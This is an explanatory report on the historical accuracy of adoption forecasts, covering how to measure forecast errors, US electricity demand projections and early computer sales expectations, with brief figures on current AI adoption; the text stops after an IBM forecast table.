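# How accurate were adoption forecasts for electricity, computers, mobile phones and the internet, and what follows for AI

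## What counts as an adoption forecast, and how is a miss measured?

An adoption forecast predicts how many people, households or firms will use a technology by some later date. Power companies, telephone operators, governments and market researchers have produced such forecasts for about a century, mostly to decide how much to build. Electricity, computers, mobile phones and the internet have now been around long enough to compare many of those forecasts with what happened. The comparison matters again because companies are committing very large sums to artificial intelligence (AI) based on forecasts of its use, and because people often say that forecasters habitually underestimate new technology. Whether they do depends partly on which cases one looks at. It also depends on which quantity the forecaster predicted and how one measures the gap between the forecast and the outcome, though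 these get less attention.

Economists call technologies like these general-purpose technologies. According to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who did much to establish the idea in the 1990s, such technologies spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists electricity, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as examples, along with the steam engine and the factory system. It does not list the mobile phone separately, though the phone is clearly a digital technology. Many economists expect AI to join the list.

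Adoption is hard to forecast because the product will have changed by the date being forecast, and some of its main uses will come from inventions nobody has made yet. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, people often use a technology very differently from how its inventors intended.

### Adoption, diffusion and depth of use

Adoption is the number or share of people, households or firms that use a technology at a given date. Diffusion is the process by which adoption spreads. Hall (2004) points out in *Innovation and Diffusion* that a potential adopter chooses between adopting now and deciding later. Adopters spend most of the money and learning time at the start, while the benefits arrive year after year. So people have a reason to wait while they are unsure, and they seldom stop once they have adopted, except with fads. For most technologies, then, the number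 of adopters rises and stays up, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about when it will rise.

An adoption rate depends on its denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the rate more than years of growth would. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Firm size explains much of the difference, because large firms adopt more, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers. Census Bureau researchers found a similar effect within a single survey in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), where 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when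 each firm was weighted by its number of employees.

The wording of a survey question can also change the size of a miss. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Allen notes that reported adoption in manufacturing jumped by 159% between the old series and the new one. A forecast that exactly matched the old manufacturing series would have looked too low by a factor of 2.6 after the Bureau changed the question.

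Another measure is depth of use, meaning how much an adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013) observe in *Technology Diffusion* that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They give the example of payment cards, where transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder. A count of cardholders captures only that share.

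For AI, the gap between any use and frequent or broad use is wide. In Allen's figures, 41% of workers used generative AI at work but only 12% used it daily. In the Census Bureau paper, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

### What people forecast

Adoption forecasts predict different quantities. Some forecasters predict the number of users. Manufacturers tend to predict units sold, which include replacements and second devices, so sales can far exceed the number of new users, or fall while the total number of users is still rising. Statistical agencies measure the share of firms that use a technology. Network operators need forecasts of traffic, which is users multiplied by use per user, and power companies need forecasts of electricity demand, which also depends on how efficient the machines become.

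Investors care about revenue, which also depends on price. If prices drop quickly, a forecaster can badly underestimate use and still overestimate revenue. Young companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually from one month, scaled up to a full year. If a company's revenue grows 10% a month, its December run-rate is about 60% higher than its actual revenue for that year, so even a correct forecast of one will not match the reported figure for the other.

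Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the measure least directly tied to the number of users. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* makes the related point that the number of workers using AI is only one factor in its effect on the labour market, since much depends on which tasks AI can do.

Several of these quantities are products of others, so errors in the factors can cancel out. Suppose someone expects 100 million users at 10 hours a month each, and the outcome is 50 million users at 20 hours each. The forecast of total hours is exactly right, even though the estimates of users and of hours per user were both wrong by a factor of two.

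### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then flat. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - m)))

N(t) is adoption in year t. K is the ceiling, where adoption levels off; it might be 80% of households if a fifth of them never want the technology. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling and climbs fastest. The growth rate r sets how steep the climb is. While adoption is still tiny, each year multiplies it by about e^r, so an r of 0.336 means growth of 40% a year. Percentage growth then falls in proportion to the room left under the ceiling, and by the midpoint it has halved. With r at 0.336, adoption takes about 13 years to get from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

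Griliches (1960), an economist who studied the spread of hybrid corn, summarised such curves by their slope, ceiling and origin, which is a start date used in place of the midpoint. Economists have offered several reasons for the shape. In one family of models, people learn about the technology from those who already have it, so word spreads slowly while adopters are few. In another, the technology's costs and earnings differ between adopters, so they adopt at different times.

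The logistic curve describes counts of adopters well, but it does much worse with measures of how much people use a technology. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 pairings of a technology with a country, mostly using measures such as output or equipment per person. The curve fitted badly in 2,084 of them, or 53%. In about half of those failures the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars and personal computers. No more than 100% of households can have electricity, but nothing comparable limits how much each household uses, so the ceiling on use can keep rising. Even for counts of adopters, early data give a forecaster little basis for estimating the ceiling.

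### The forecast ratio

The simplest measure of a miss is the forecast ratio, the actual figure divided by the forecast. A ratio of 3 means the forecast was too low, at a third of the actual figure, while a ratio of 0.5 means it was too high, at twice the actual figure.

Most people use percentages instead, but the percentage difference between two numbers depends on which one is the base. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) gives an example in which one item costs 200 marks and another costs 250. The second is 25% more expensive than the first, but the first is only 20% cheaper than the second. The distortion becomes serious when misses are large. If two forecasts are both 10 and the actual figures are 50 and 2, both forecasts are wrong by a factor of five, but as a percentage of the actual figure, the first is 80% too low and the second is 400%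 too high.

| Measure | Actual 50 | Actual 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast ratio | 5 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Error as % of the forecast | +400% | -80% | +160% |
| Error as % of the actual | +80% | -400% | -160% |
| Natural log of the ratio | +1.61 | -1.61 | 0 |

In these two cases, dividing each miss by the forecast would suggest that forecasters underestimate, while dividing by the actual figure would suggest that they overestimate. Only the logarithm treats the misses as equal and opposite, because the logarithms of 5 and one fifth differ only in sign. This matters when judging which way forecasts lean.

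Tornqvist and his co-authors showed that the natural logarithm is the only measure of relative change that both adds up across successive steps and agrees with ordinary percentages when changes are small. Logs also add across the parts of a forecast. If a forecaster was too low by a factor of two on users and three on use per user, the forecast of total use was too low by a factor of six, and the log of that miss is the sum of the logs of the other two.

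Statisticians have instead tried to improve on percentage errors. One such measure, the symmetric percentage error, divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual figure. It gives both misses in the table the same size, but it can never exceed 200%, however bad the forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) also warns that it is less symmetric than its name suggests. With an actual figure of 100, a forecast of 110 scores about 9.5% and a forecast of 90 about 10.5%.

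Businesses mostly judge forecasts by average percentage error, with the actual figure as the base. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* (Tofallis, 2015) found that choosing between methods this way systematically favors those that predict too little, because a forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Tofallis recommends using the log of the ratio of forecast to actual instead. Inverting the ratio only flips the sign.

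The average log in the table is zero, which correctly shows no lean in either direction, but both forecasts were very inaccurate, and the average doesn't measure the size of their misses. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, therefore recommends the median log ratio for the lean and a separate symmetric measure for the size of the typical miss.

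The ratio also has weaknesses. A forecast that 50% of households will adopt can be too low by a factor of two at most, so forecasts of shares made late in diffusion cannot be underestimates by a large factor. Productivity growth can be close to zero or negative, which makes a ratio meaningless, so a difference in percentage points works better. If a technology fails and ends up with no users, the ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so an analyst who averages logs has to drop the case or make up a number for it. Dropping it is selection on success (judging forecasts only for technologies that later succeeded), which makes forecasters look too cautious.

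### When a timing error looks like a level error

If adoption grows 40% a year, and a forecast has the right growth rate but expects every level three years too late, actual adoption in any given year will be 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, times the forecast. The same miss can be reported as a gross underestimate of the level or as a three-year error in the date. With the same three-year error, the ratio would be 1.16 at 5% growth and 8 at 100% growth, so forecasts of fast-growing technologies will show bigger misses in level even when the forecasters are no worse at judging dates.

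When adoption follows an S-curve, the ratio of actual to forecast adoption shrinks as adoption nears its ceiling, so the apparent size of a miss depends on the year in which it is checked. Suppose adoption has a ceiling of 80%, early growth of 40% a year and a midpoint in year 10, and a forecaster gets only the midpoint wrong, putting it in year 13. In year 2 actual adoption is 5.1% against a forecast of 1.9%, a ratio of 2.6. In year 10 it is 40% against 21%, a ratio of 1.9. By year 20 it is 77% against 73%, a ratio of 1.1.

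One can also convert a gap in levels into years. Comin and Mestieri describe a "usage lag", the number of years since the United States last had the level of use that another country has now. By that measure, Uruguay's electricity output per person in 1990 was 41 years behind. The equivalent for a forecast is the number of years between the forecast's target year and the year when use actually reached the predicted level. Where yearly data exist, both the ratio and the number of years early or late are worth reporting.

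Either figure should be reported with its horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. An error of a factor of two is poor for a forecast one year ahead but respectable for one 20 years ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how forecast errors grow with the horizon, using the costs of 53 technologies rather than their adoption. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The shocks accumulate, so errors grow with the horizon even when the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. If the shocks are independent, a horizon four times as long doubles the typical error in log cost. Adjusting for this growth let them put forecasts for different technologies and horizons on a common scale.

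### Which statements anyone can score

To compute a ratio, one needs a forecast with a number and a date, and a later measurement of the same quantity, made in the same way for the same population. Anyone could score the invented forecast "By December 2030, 40% of US firms will tell the Census Bureau that they use AI in a business function". "AI will be everywhere soon" has no number or date to compare with the outcome. Later events can refute "ordinary people will never want one", but nobody can measure how far off it was.

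Much of the folklore about bad technology forecasts consists of remarks like these. They can be good evidence of what an informed person thought, if the quotation is genuine. But they don't belong in a table of forecast errors, because people repeat the ones that turned out to be funny and nobody collects the dull ones that came true.

Several kinds of statement are borderline. A forecast with a low and a high figure can be checked by whether the outcome fell between them, though a wide enough range is unlikely to be wrong. A conditional forecast ("if the price halves, half of all households will buy") counts only if the condition came about. Some forecasts survive only in a later account by the person who made them, and these should be scored only if a document from the time confirms them. Farmer and Lafond remark that the accuracy of expert forecasts is very hard to assess, so they instead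 tested a simple rule, having it predict from only the data available up to a given point in the past. This measures how good the rule would have been, but what real forecasters told their employers and the public at the time can only be learned from what they published.

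## How wrong were forecasts of electricity use?

American forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated electricity use. In the 1930s private power companies thought that few of the farms still without electricity had much use for it, but within twenty years about nine farms in ten had it. Official forecasts of the country's total use were also too low until about 1960. Most long-range forecasts from the next two decades were too high, some by a factor of two, and utilities ordered power plants to meet the demand forecast.

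### Farms without power

By 1930 more than eight in ten homes in American cities and towns had electricity, but only one farm in ten got power from a central station. In *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935), Morris Cooke, an engineer and the first head of the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), put much of the blame on the power companies' reluctance to extend their lines. President Franklin Roosevelt created the REA on 11 May 1935. According to RE Magazine's *The IOUs Showed Their Cards Early*, the government at first expected private companies to take the lead, since they had the staff, equipment and experience. Nine days after the REA was created, Cooke invited their leaders to a meeting.

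That summer, a committee of the companies' executives replied that very few farms needing electricity for major farm work were still without it, so new rural customers would mostly want it for the house. They thought the obstacle was that farmers could not finance wiring and appliances, rather than the rates.

These views matched the way the companies already did business. They treated the farmer as a small household customer, Cooke wrote, and households paid notoriously high rates. A large factory could build its own plant if the company refused it a good price, but few farmers could afford to. The companies also built rural lines to designs meant for cities, and Griggs County Historical Society's *Electricity in the Rural Areas* names the resulting cost as the main obstacle of the time. In 1933 Cooke and a small staff calculated that a rural line could cost $300 to $1,500 less per mile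 than the companies claimed. Near Red Wing, Minnesota, researchers had also tested appliances, running a six-mile line to 20 farms and equipping ten of them with nearly every electrical machine then on the market. Those farmers paid more for power, but their total operating costs fell.

A power line to a farm costs the same whether the farmer runs two light bulbs or a milking machine. A company that expects little use must charge a lot per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to recover that cost, and the high price keeps use low. The forecast therefore looks correct as long as the same company sets the price.

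The REA lent money for lines, and later for wiring and appliances, on terms that private companies proved unable or unwilling to accept, according to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*. It turned to cooperatives owned by farmers. *25 Per Cent of Farms Have Electric Service*, a newspaper item from about 1940, reports that the number of farms with power rose from 743,954 in 1935, about one in nine, to 1.7 million five years later, or one in four. The share reached about nine in ten by the early 1950s. The REA accounted for 400,000 of the roughly 950,000 farms that gained power by 1940, so other suppliers, including private companies, connected more than half.

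The committee gave no number or date, so its statement has no exact forecast ratio. If it meant that the share of farms with power would not rise above one in nine, the level at the time, it was too low by a factor of about eight. The number of farms with power rose less, roughly sixfold, because farms were closing in these years.

The companies may still have been right about demand at their own prices. The American Public Power Association's *Forecasting Future Electric Power Requirements* (1960) counts a farmer many miles from the nearest line as zero future demand, however much power he could use, unless somebody has a definite plan to supply him at a price he can afford. The companies were wrong about what would happen once somebody else offered different terms. The association represents publicly owned utilities, and both it and Cooke had an interest in cheap public power, so their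 account of the companies' attitudes deserves some caution, though the counts of connected farms don't depend on it.

### Official forecasts up to 1960

Most of the association's paper attacks the Federal Power Commission, the federal regulator, for forecasting too little growth in the country's total electricity use. Its examples vary in quality. In 1935 the Commission estimated that utilities would need to produce a little over 85 billion kWh a year once industry recovered from the Depression, but they generated more than 95 billion that same year, 1.1 times the estimate. In 1940 the Commission itself criticized the utilities because growth in demand between September and December was 22% larger than they had predicted. However, they had forecast a December level of about 27.3 million kilowatts, and the actual level was 27.8 million, only 1.02 times the forecast.

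The longer forecasts were worse. Just before the Korean War, the highest of the many estimates of utility output in 1960 was 657 billion kWh. Actual output was about 755 billion. In 1952, a presidential commission on raw materials predicted that the country would generate 1,400 billion kWh in 1975, including what factories generated for themselves. The actual figure was about 2,000 billion. The Federal Power Commission published new forecasts in 1954, 1956, 1958 and 1959, each higher than the one before, and its figure for 1975 rose by about 23% in four years.

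In its 1954 forecast, the Commission explained its caution by saying it was obvious that no part of the economy could grow faster than the whole indefinitely. But utility output grew by 9 to 9.5% a year between 1946 and 1958, much faster than the economy.

The association thought it reasonable to extend that growth rate, which gave about 4,600 billion kWh in 1980. *Electrical World*, a trade journal, expected 3,184 billion, and the Commission 2,084 billion. Utilities actually generated 2,286 billion. The Commission's forecast was about 10% too low, while the association's was twice the actual figure, and even by 2025 the United States had never generated 4,600 billion kWh in a year. The Commission's forecast was too low because output grew much faster in the late 1960s than it had predicted. It predicted growth in the 1970s almost exactly, at 4.2% a year against an actual 4.1%, though the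 association complained that neither the Commission nor the journal gave any reason for expecting a slowdown. Forecasters had aimed too low for 25 years, and people who had seen this naturally expected higher growth, but for 1980 their forecasts were too high.

### Seven per cent a year

Over the first seven decades of the twentieth century, American electricity use roughly doubled every ten years, or grew about 7% a year. Multiplying last year's figure by 1.07 was a simple way to forecast and had worked for decades. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes a variant of this method. In the 1960s, an analyst named Starr noticed that the share of the country's primary energy (energy in raw form, such as coal) used to make electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year. He extended the trend to about 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. His calculation left out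 prices, and he did not consider when the growth would stop, although a share cannot exceed 100%.

The Federal Power Commission also expected electricity use to keep doubling. When it finished a National Power Survey in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's *Letter to the Chairman, Federal Power Commission* (The American Presidency Project, 1964) said the country's electricity requirements would double or triple by 1980. Use rose to 2.3 times its 1964 level, within that very wide range. The *1970 National Power Survey*, which the Commission offered as a general guide and not a firm plan, projected that continued doubling would bring the total to about 5,800 billion kWh in 1990. The country generated about 3,000 billion kWh that year.

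By then the utilities had begun to pool their ten-year forecasts through the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that NERC's projections since 1974 had proved too high and that NERC had cut its projected growth rate every year. On a chart, the successive forecasts form a fan, each starting lower and rising less steeply than the last. According to figures collected by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the utilities' forecast of annual growth fell from 5.7% in 1977 to 4.0% in 1980, 2.8% in 1983 and 2.2% in 1985.

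The outcomes in the table come from federal statistics. For growth-rate forecasts, the ratio compares the forecast and actual levels after ten years. Peak demand is the highest load at any one time, which determines how many plants a utility needs.

| Forecaster and year | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission, 1952 | Generation in 1975, billion kWh | 1,400 | about 2,000 | 1.4 |
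| Federal Power Commission, 1960 | Generation in 1980, billion kWh | 2,084 | 2,286 | 1.10 |
| *Electrical World*, 1960 | Generation in 1980, billion kWh | 3,184 | 2,286 | 0.72 |
| Extension of 1946–58 growth, 1960 | Generation in 1980, billion kWh | 4,600 | 2,286 | 0.50 |
| National Power Survey, 1964 | Use in 1980 as a multiple of 1964 | 2 to 3 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 0.8 |
| National Power Survey, 1970 | Generation in 1990, billion kWh | about 5,800 | about 3,000 | 0.5 |
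| Utilities, 1977 | Yearly growth to 1987 | 5.7% | about 2.3% | 0.7 |
| Utilities, about 1980 | Summer peak in 1989, million kW | 611 | about 524 | 0.86 |
| Utilities, 1985 | Yearly growth to 1995 | 2.2% | about 3% | 1.1 |

The 7% trend depended partly on falling prices. For decades larger and better plants had made electricity cheaper, which encouraged people to use more. Suppose the economy grows 4% a year, electricity use keeps pace with it, and each 1% cut in price eventually adds 0.75% to use. If prices fall 4% a year, use grows by about 7% a year. If prices instead rise 2% a year and the economy grows only 3%, use grows by about 1.5%. After ten years, the ratio of actual use to a forecast of 7% growth is about 0.6. These numbers are invented, but utilities faced the same combination of rising prices and slower growth after the oil embargo of 1973, when fuel became expensive and the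 economy slowed. Because people replace refrigerators and air conditioners only when they wear out, use kept adjusting to the higher prices for years.

*NERC summary load forecasts*, National Economic Research Associates' review of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, gives much the same explanation. The economy slowed unexpectedly, and the utilities either thought the higher prices were temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

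Prices don't explain all of the error, though. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast American energy use in 2000 using prices close to the actual prices in 2000, but their forecast was still more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite work showing that models of this type match actual energy use in 2000 only if the prices entered are several times higher than the real ones. The likely reason is that the models could not represent the technical improvements that higher prices set off.

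Counting appliances worked better in at least one case. In the 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission argued that air conditioning could therefore add little more to demand, and correctly concluded that electricity growth would slow. Craig and colleagues note that the argument could have failed if people had decided to keep their homes cooler or build bigger ones, which would have raised depth of use.

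After a decade of cutting their forecasts, utilities began to underestimate demand when real electricity prices started to fall. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, a mid-1980s article, noted that utilities had not anticipated strong demand in 1984. They had attributed an earlier surge to the weather and may have overlooked the falling prices. According to *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004), NERC underestimated the growth of peak demand in every period checked from 1983 on.

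### What utilities built on the forecasts

Some of the high forecasts were sales material, as Craig and colleagues say of a 1962 report by the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The report argued for sustained growth in demand, with nuclear plants taking a rising share. The Commission's later estimates were not independent of other official ones. Cochran points out in *Electrical Energy Demand Forecasts* that the Commission's 1968 and 1970 cost-benefit analyses of a new type of reactor extended a series that the Federal Power Commission had developed.

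Around 1980, utilities still planned to raise their generating capacity from 545 million to 778 million kilowatts within ten years, mostly with nuclear and coal plants (Miller 1980, *The DOE National Power Grid Recommendations*). In the end they cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The best-known failure was that of the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, which started building five reactors because it expected demand to grow steeply. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

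Slow demand was only one cause of the trouble. The Atomic Energy Commission had predicted that reactors would become cheaper, but they did not. Interest rates also rose, and regulators tightened the rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Low forecasts can also be risky. GAO's *Electricity Planning*, a report by Congress's auditors, warned that utilities and their customers risk significant losses if new plants supply substantially more or less power than people need.

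By the 2000s, construction followed forecasts less closely. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the plans of 12 large utilities in the western United States with what they later bought and built. Together, the utilities added roughly the capacity they had planned, even though demand grew far less than they had forecast. Some of the new capacity replaced old plants.

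### The retrospectives, and how error grew with the horizon

William Ascher's *Forecasting* (1978) was an early attempt to measure the accuracy of many American forecasts, covering population, the economy, transport and energy. Ascher concluded that accuracy depended more on a forecaster's core assumptions than on the sophistication of the method, and that recent forecasts were more accurate than old ones largely because their assumptions were more up to date. He used the term "assumption drag" for keeping an assumption after events had contradicted it. The utilities' slowness to abandon their assumption of 7% annual growth is a good example.

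Craig and colleagues examined forecasts of total energy use in 2000 made at least two decades ahead. The Department of Energy had collected dozens of these from the 1970s, and actual use fell at the very bottom of their range. The last official forecast before the 1973 embargo was 201 exajoules, but actual use was 103, or 0.51 times the forecast. One of the forecasters lowered it to 172 in 1975, which was still far too high. These figures include oil and gas as well as electricity, so they are only indirect evidence about electricity forecasts.

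Forecasts made further ahead were not always less accurate. *Resources in America's Future*, a study from 1963, gave a middle figure of 141 exajoules for energy use in 2000, which was closer to the actual figure than Hudson and Jorgenson's 168, made 16 years later. The same study was almost exactly right for 1980, but by luck. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and slower than forecast in the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled.

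Carvallo and colleagues compared western utilities' plans from 2003 to 2007 with actual electricity use through 2014. Eleven of the 12 utilities had overestimated the growth of energy use, and 8 of the 11 that forecast peak demand had overestimated that too. The utilities had expected energy use to grow 0.6% to 2.6% a year, but for most of them it hardly grew. Over the whole period, the total error ranged from 2% too low to 19% too high, with a median of about 6.5% too high.

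The recession that began in 2008 caused much of the error, and planners in 2005 could hardly have been expected to predict its timing. But the utilities kept overestimating afterwards. Avista, a utility in the Northwest, predicted in 2009 that the recession would end by 2011, and it still assumed so in its 2011 plan. It did not report a recovery in local population and job growth until 2015. The utilities that had projected the fastest growth in electricity use had the slowest actual growth. More complex models did somewhat better than simple ones, though the authors thought the benefit to planning was small. An earlier review of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which Craig and colleagues cite, found that statistical models based on prices and incomes did no better than extending trends and using judgement.

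The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has the longest consistent record of forecasts. It publishes projections nearly every year and later compares them with what happened. *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers editions since 1994, found that projections of electricity sales were off by 7.4% on average and too high 70.5% of the time. EIA stresses that it projects what would happen under existing laws, so its projections tend to be too high when new efficiency rules are introduced. *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that projections of total energy use were also usually too high. Use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s while successive editions projected growth, which EIA attributes to new laws, the 2008 crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards industries that use less energy.

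EIA also reports how widely the errors for electricity sales spread at each horizon, as a standard deviation:

| Years after the first projected year | Spread of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.6% |
| 8 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 15 | 12.3% |

The typical error tripled between year two and year eight of the forecasts, from 2.3% to 7.0%, whereas independent yearly shocks would only have doubled it. Error grew by about 0.8 percentage points a year, almost in proportion to time, as one would expect if each edition had the growth rate slightly wrong and the mistake compounded. In the 2003 edition, for example, projected sales were 2.2% too high for 2007 and 17.4% too high for 2013, according to a table in an earlier EIA review. The figures for long horizons rest on fewer editions, and the periods those editions cover overlap, so a single recession can affect many of them at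 once.

Some evidence suggests that energy forecasting has become harder. In a paper on how volatile and unpredictable American energy use is, Sherwin, Henrion and Azevedo (2018) examined the agency's old projections and found that extreme errors across the energy system had become more common in the most recent decade of its data.

In the same years that EIA overestimated total electricity use, which was mature, it used the same model and underestimated wind and solar power, which were growing quickly from a small base. In the editions from 2007 on, its projections of solar generation were too low about 80% of the time and missed by 46% on average, and those for wind were too low about 84% of the time. This was partly because EIA had to assume that tax credits would expire as existing law specified, but Congress kept extending them. Costs also fell faster than EIA expected.

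## Was the spread of computers underestimated?

In the late 1940s even computing experts thought a handful of large machines would be enough for a whole country. From about 1950 the published forecasts were mostly optimistic, and sales kept up with them. Inside IBM, the company that came to dominate the industry, planners kept underestimating demand for their own smaller machines, in one case by a factor of about 40. Then in the early 1980s the industry made the opposite mistake and expected computers to reach most homes long before they did. The two remarks people quote most often to show that experts underestimated computers are poor evidence that they did.

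### The Watson and Olsen remarks

Thomas Watson Sr., who ran IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was "a world market for about five computers". Shapiro, researching the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reports in *Our Daily Bleg* that he found no record of the remark before a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. IBM says people misunderstood what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders on 28 April 1953, which was that IBM had taken the plans for one machine, the 701, to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had received 18. A biography of the father from the IEEE Computer Society also calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

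The 1943 remark can't count as a forecast, since nobody has shown that Watson made it. His son's figure is a real numerical expectation, with a forecast ratio of 3.6, but it covers only the orders from one sales trip for one machine. He also gave it after the trip, to shareholders who would have welcomed news of its success.

Ken Olsen, the head of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly told a 1977 meeting of the World Future Society that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016) traces the remark to a 1984 collection of experts' mistakes, which took it from a 1982 interview with David Ahl, who had worked at DEC. Ahl also gave another version, in which Olsen said it at a company meeting where Ahl was proposing that DEC sell a personal computer. Both versions come from a man whose project Olsen had refused to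 support.

Olsen said in 2000 that he had kept computers at home almost from the start, and that he had objected only to a computer that controlled the whole household. Snopes, a fact-checking website, accepts this and calls the usual story a legend. But his explanation came 23 years later, and he had an obvious reason to prefer it. Either way, the remark contains no number or date, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

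Olsen came closer to making a forecast in 1983, when *Business Week* apparently quoted him as saying that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. O'Toole had found this only in a search excerpt and had not checked the printed page. If the quotation is genuine, Olsen was wrong. In another excerpt, which Goranson (2016) found in a 1982 trade magazine, Olsen said, with some justification, that home computers were sitting unused in closets.

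### From pessimism to optimism, 1945 to 1964

Some experts did expect as little demand for computers as Watson's supposed remark suggests. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Around that time, Douglas Hartree, who had more experience with calculating machines than anyone else in Britain, told Bowden that three computers then under construction could do all the calculations the country would ever need. *Business Week* wrote in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 had been that eight or ten machines would satisfy everyone, according to *The Entrance of IBM* (History of Computer Communications). *Big Blues*, Carroll's 1993 history of IBM, reports that a study commissioned by Watson Sr. found that all American companies together would need only a handful.

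These are later recollections, and people may have sharpened them, but they agree with one another. Hartree also used to tell the story at his own expense. His reasoning was sensible for 1950, when scientists and engineers did most of the heavy calculation and three fast machines could probably have handled it. But he treated the amount of calculation as fixed, much as the power companies had treated farmers' use of electricity, and when calculation became cheap people found far more things to calculate. The American government alone had 10 computers in 1954, 45 in 1955 and 531 in 1960, according to *The Impact of ADP on the Future Managerial Environment* (Garrett, 1965), a US Army report on automatic data processing.

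The most systematic study of these early expectations is a 2004 article by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho, *Predicting the market evolution of computers*. They read what people had published about the prospects for computers from the mid-1940s to 1964, by which time computers were clearly a commercial success. They wanted to compare the hypothesis that nobody had foreseen the computer's potential with the hypothesis that most market forecasts are far too optimistic.

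Schnaars and Carvalho found that forecasters were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from 1958 onward, according to the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*. They concluded that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives, but only before 1950. Expectations then soared, and they would have looked foolish if sales had not soared as well. By the early 1960s Watson Jr. was saying he could see no real limit to the industry's growth.

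The study's conclusion is about published opinion, and people who publish forecasts for a new machine are often enthusiasts or are selling it. Managers who had to decide how many machines to build could be much more cautious, as IBM's were. The study also covers only one technology, which succeeded. Schnaars had argued in earlier work that most forecasts of new markets are too high, and a reader in 1955 could not have known that computers would be an exception.

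The ways people used computers fell short of the optimism of the 1950s, though sales may have kept up with it. Garrett recalled articles about automatic factories, and about offices where anyone could get information by pressing a button. Ten to fifteen years later, clerks were punching data on to cards or tape, and only programmers and operators could communicate with the computer.

By the 1960s the industry was forecasting the number of installed machines. Walter Finke of the computer maker Honeywell said that installations would pass 20,000 in 1965. He was forecasting less than a year ahead, so he was mostly counting machines that customers already had or had ordered. He also expected growth in the total to start slowing that year as early computers wore out. That second forecast is hard to score, because growth can slow in percentage terms while the number of machines added each year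 keeps rising.

Garrett went further and expected buyers to keep spending more, but on fewer, more expensive machines. But much cheaper computers, called minicomputers, were about to spread. Olsen's company launched one of the best known, the PDP-8, in 1965 for about $18,000, and the number of computers kept climbing into the 1970s. Some people had expected this, and Garrett himself quoted a prediction that small computers renting for $150 to $350 a month would appear by the mid-1960s.

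### IBM's forecasts for its own machines

IBM's sales expectations for three machines have both numbers and outcomes. They come from company histories, memoirs and interviews, so the ratios are rough.

| Who expected it, and when | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, about 1951 | Orders for the 701 from one sales trip | 5 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Two IBM managers, about 1951 | Customers for the 701 | 30 | 19 | 0.6 |
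| IBM executives, about 1953 | Sales of the 650 | about 50 | nearly 2,000 | about 40 |
| IBM's corporate planners, about 1981 | PCs sold in three years | 200,000 | 1 million | 5 |
| IBM's PC team, about 1981 | PCs sold in three years | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |

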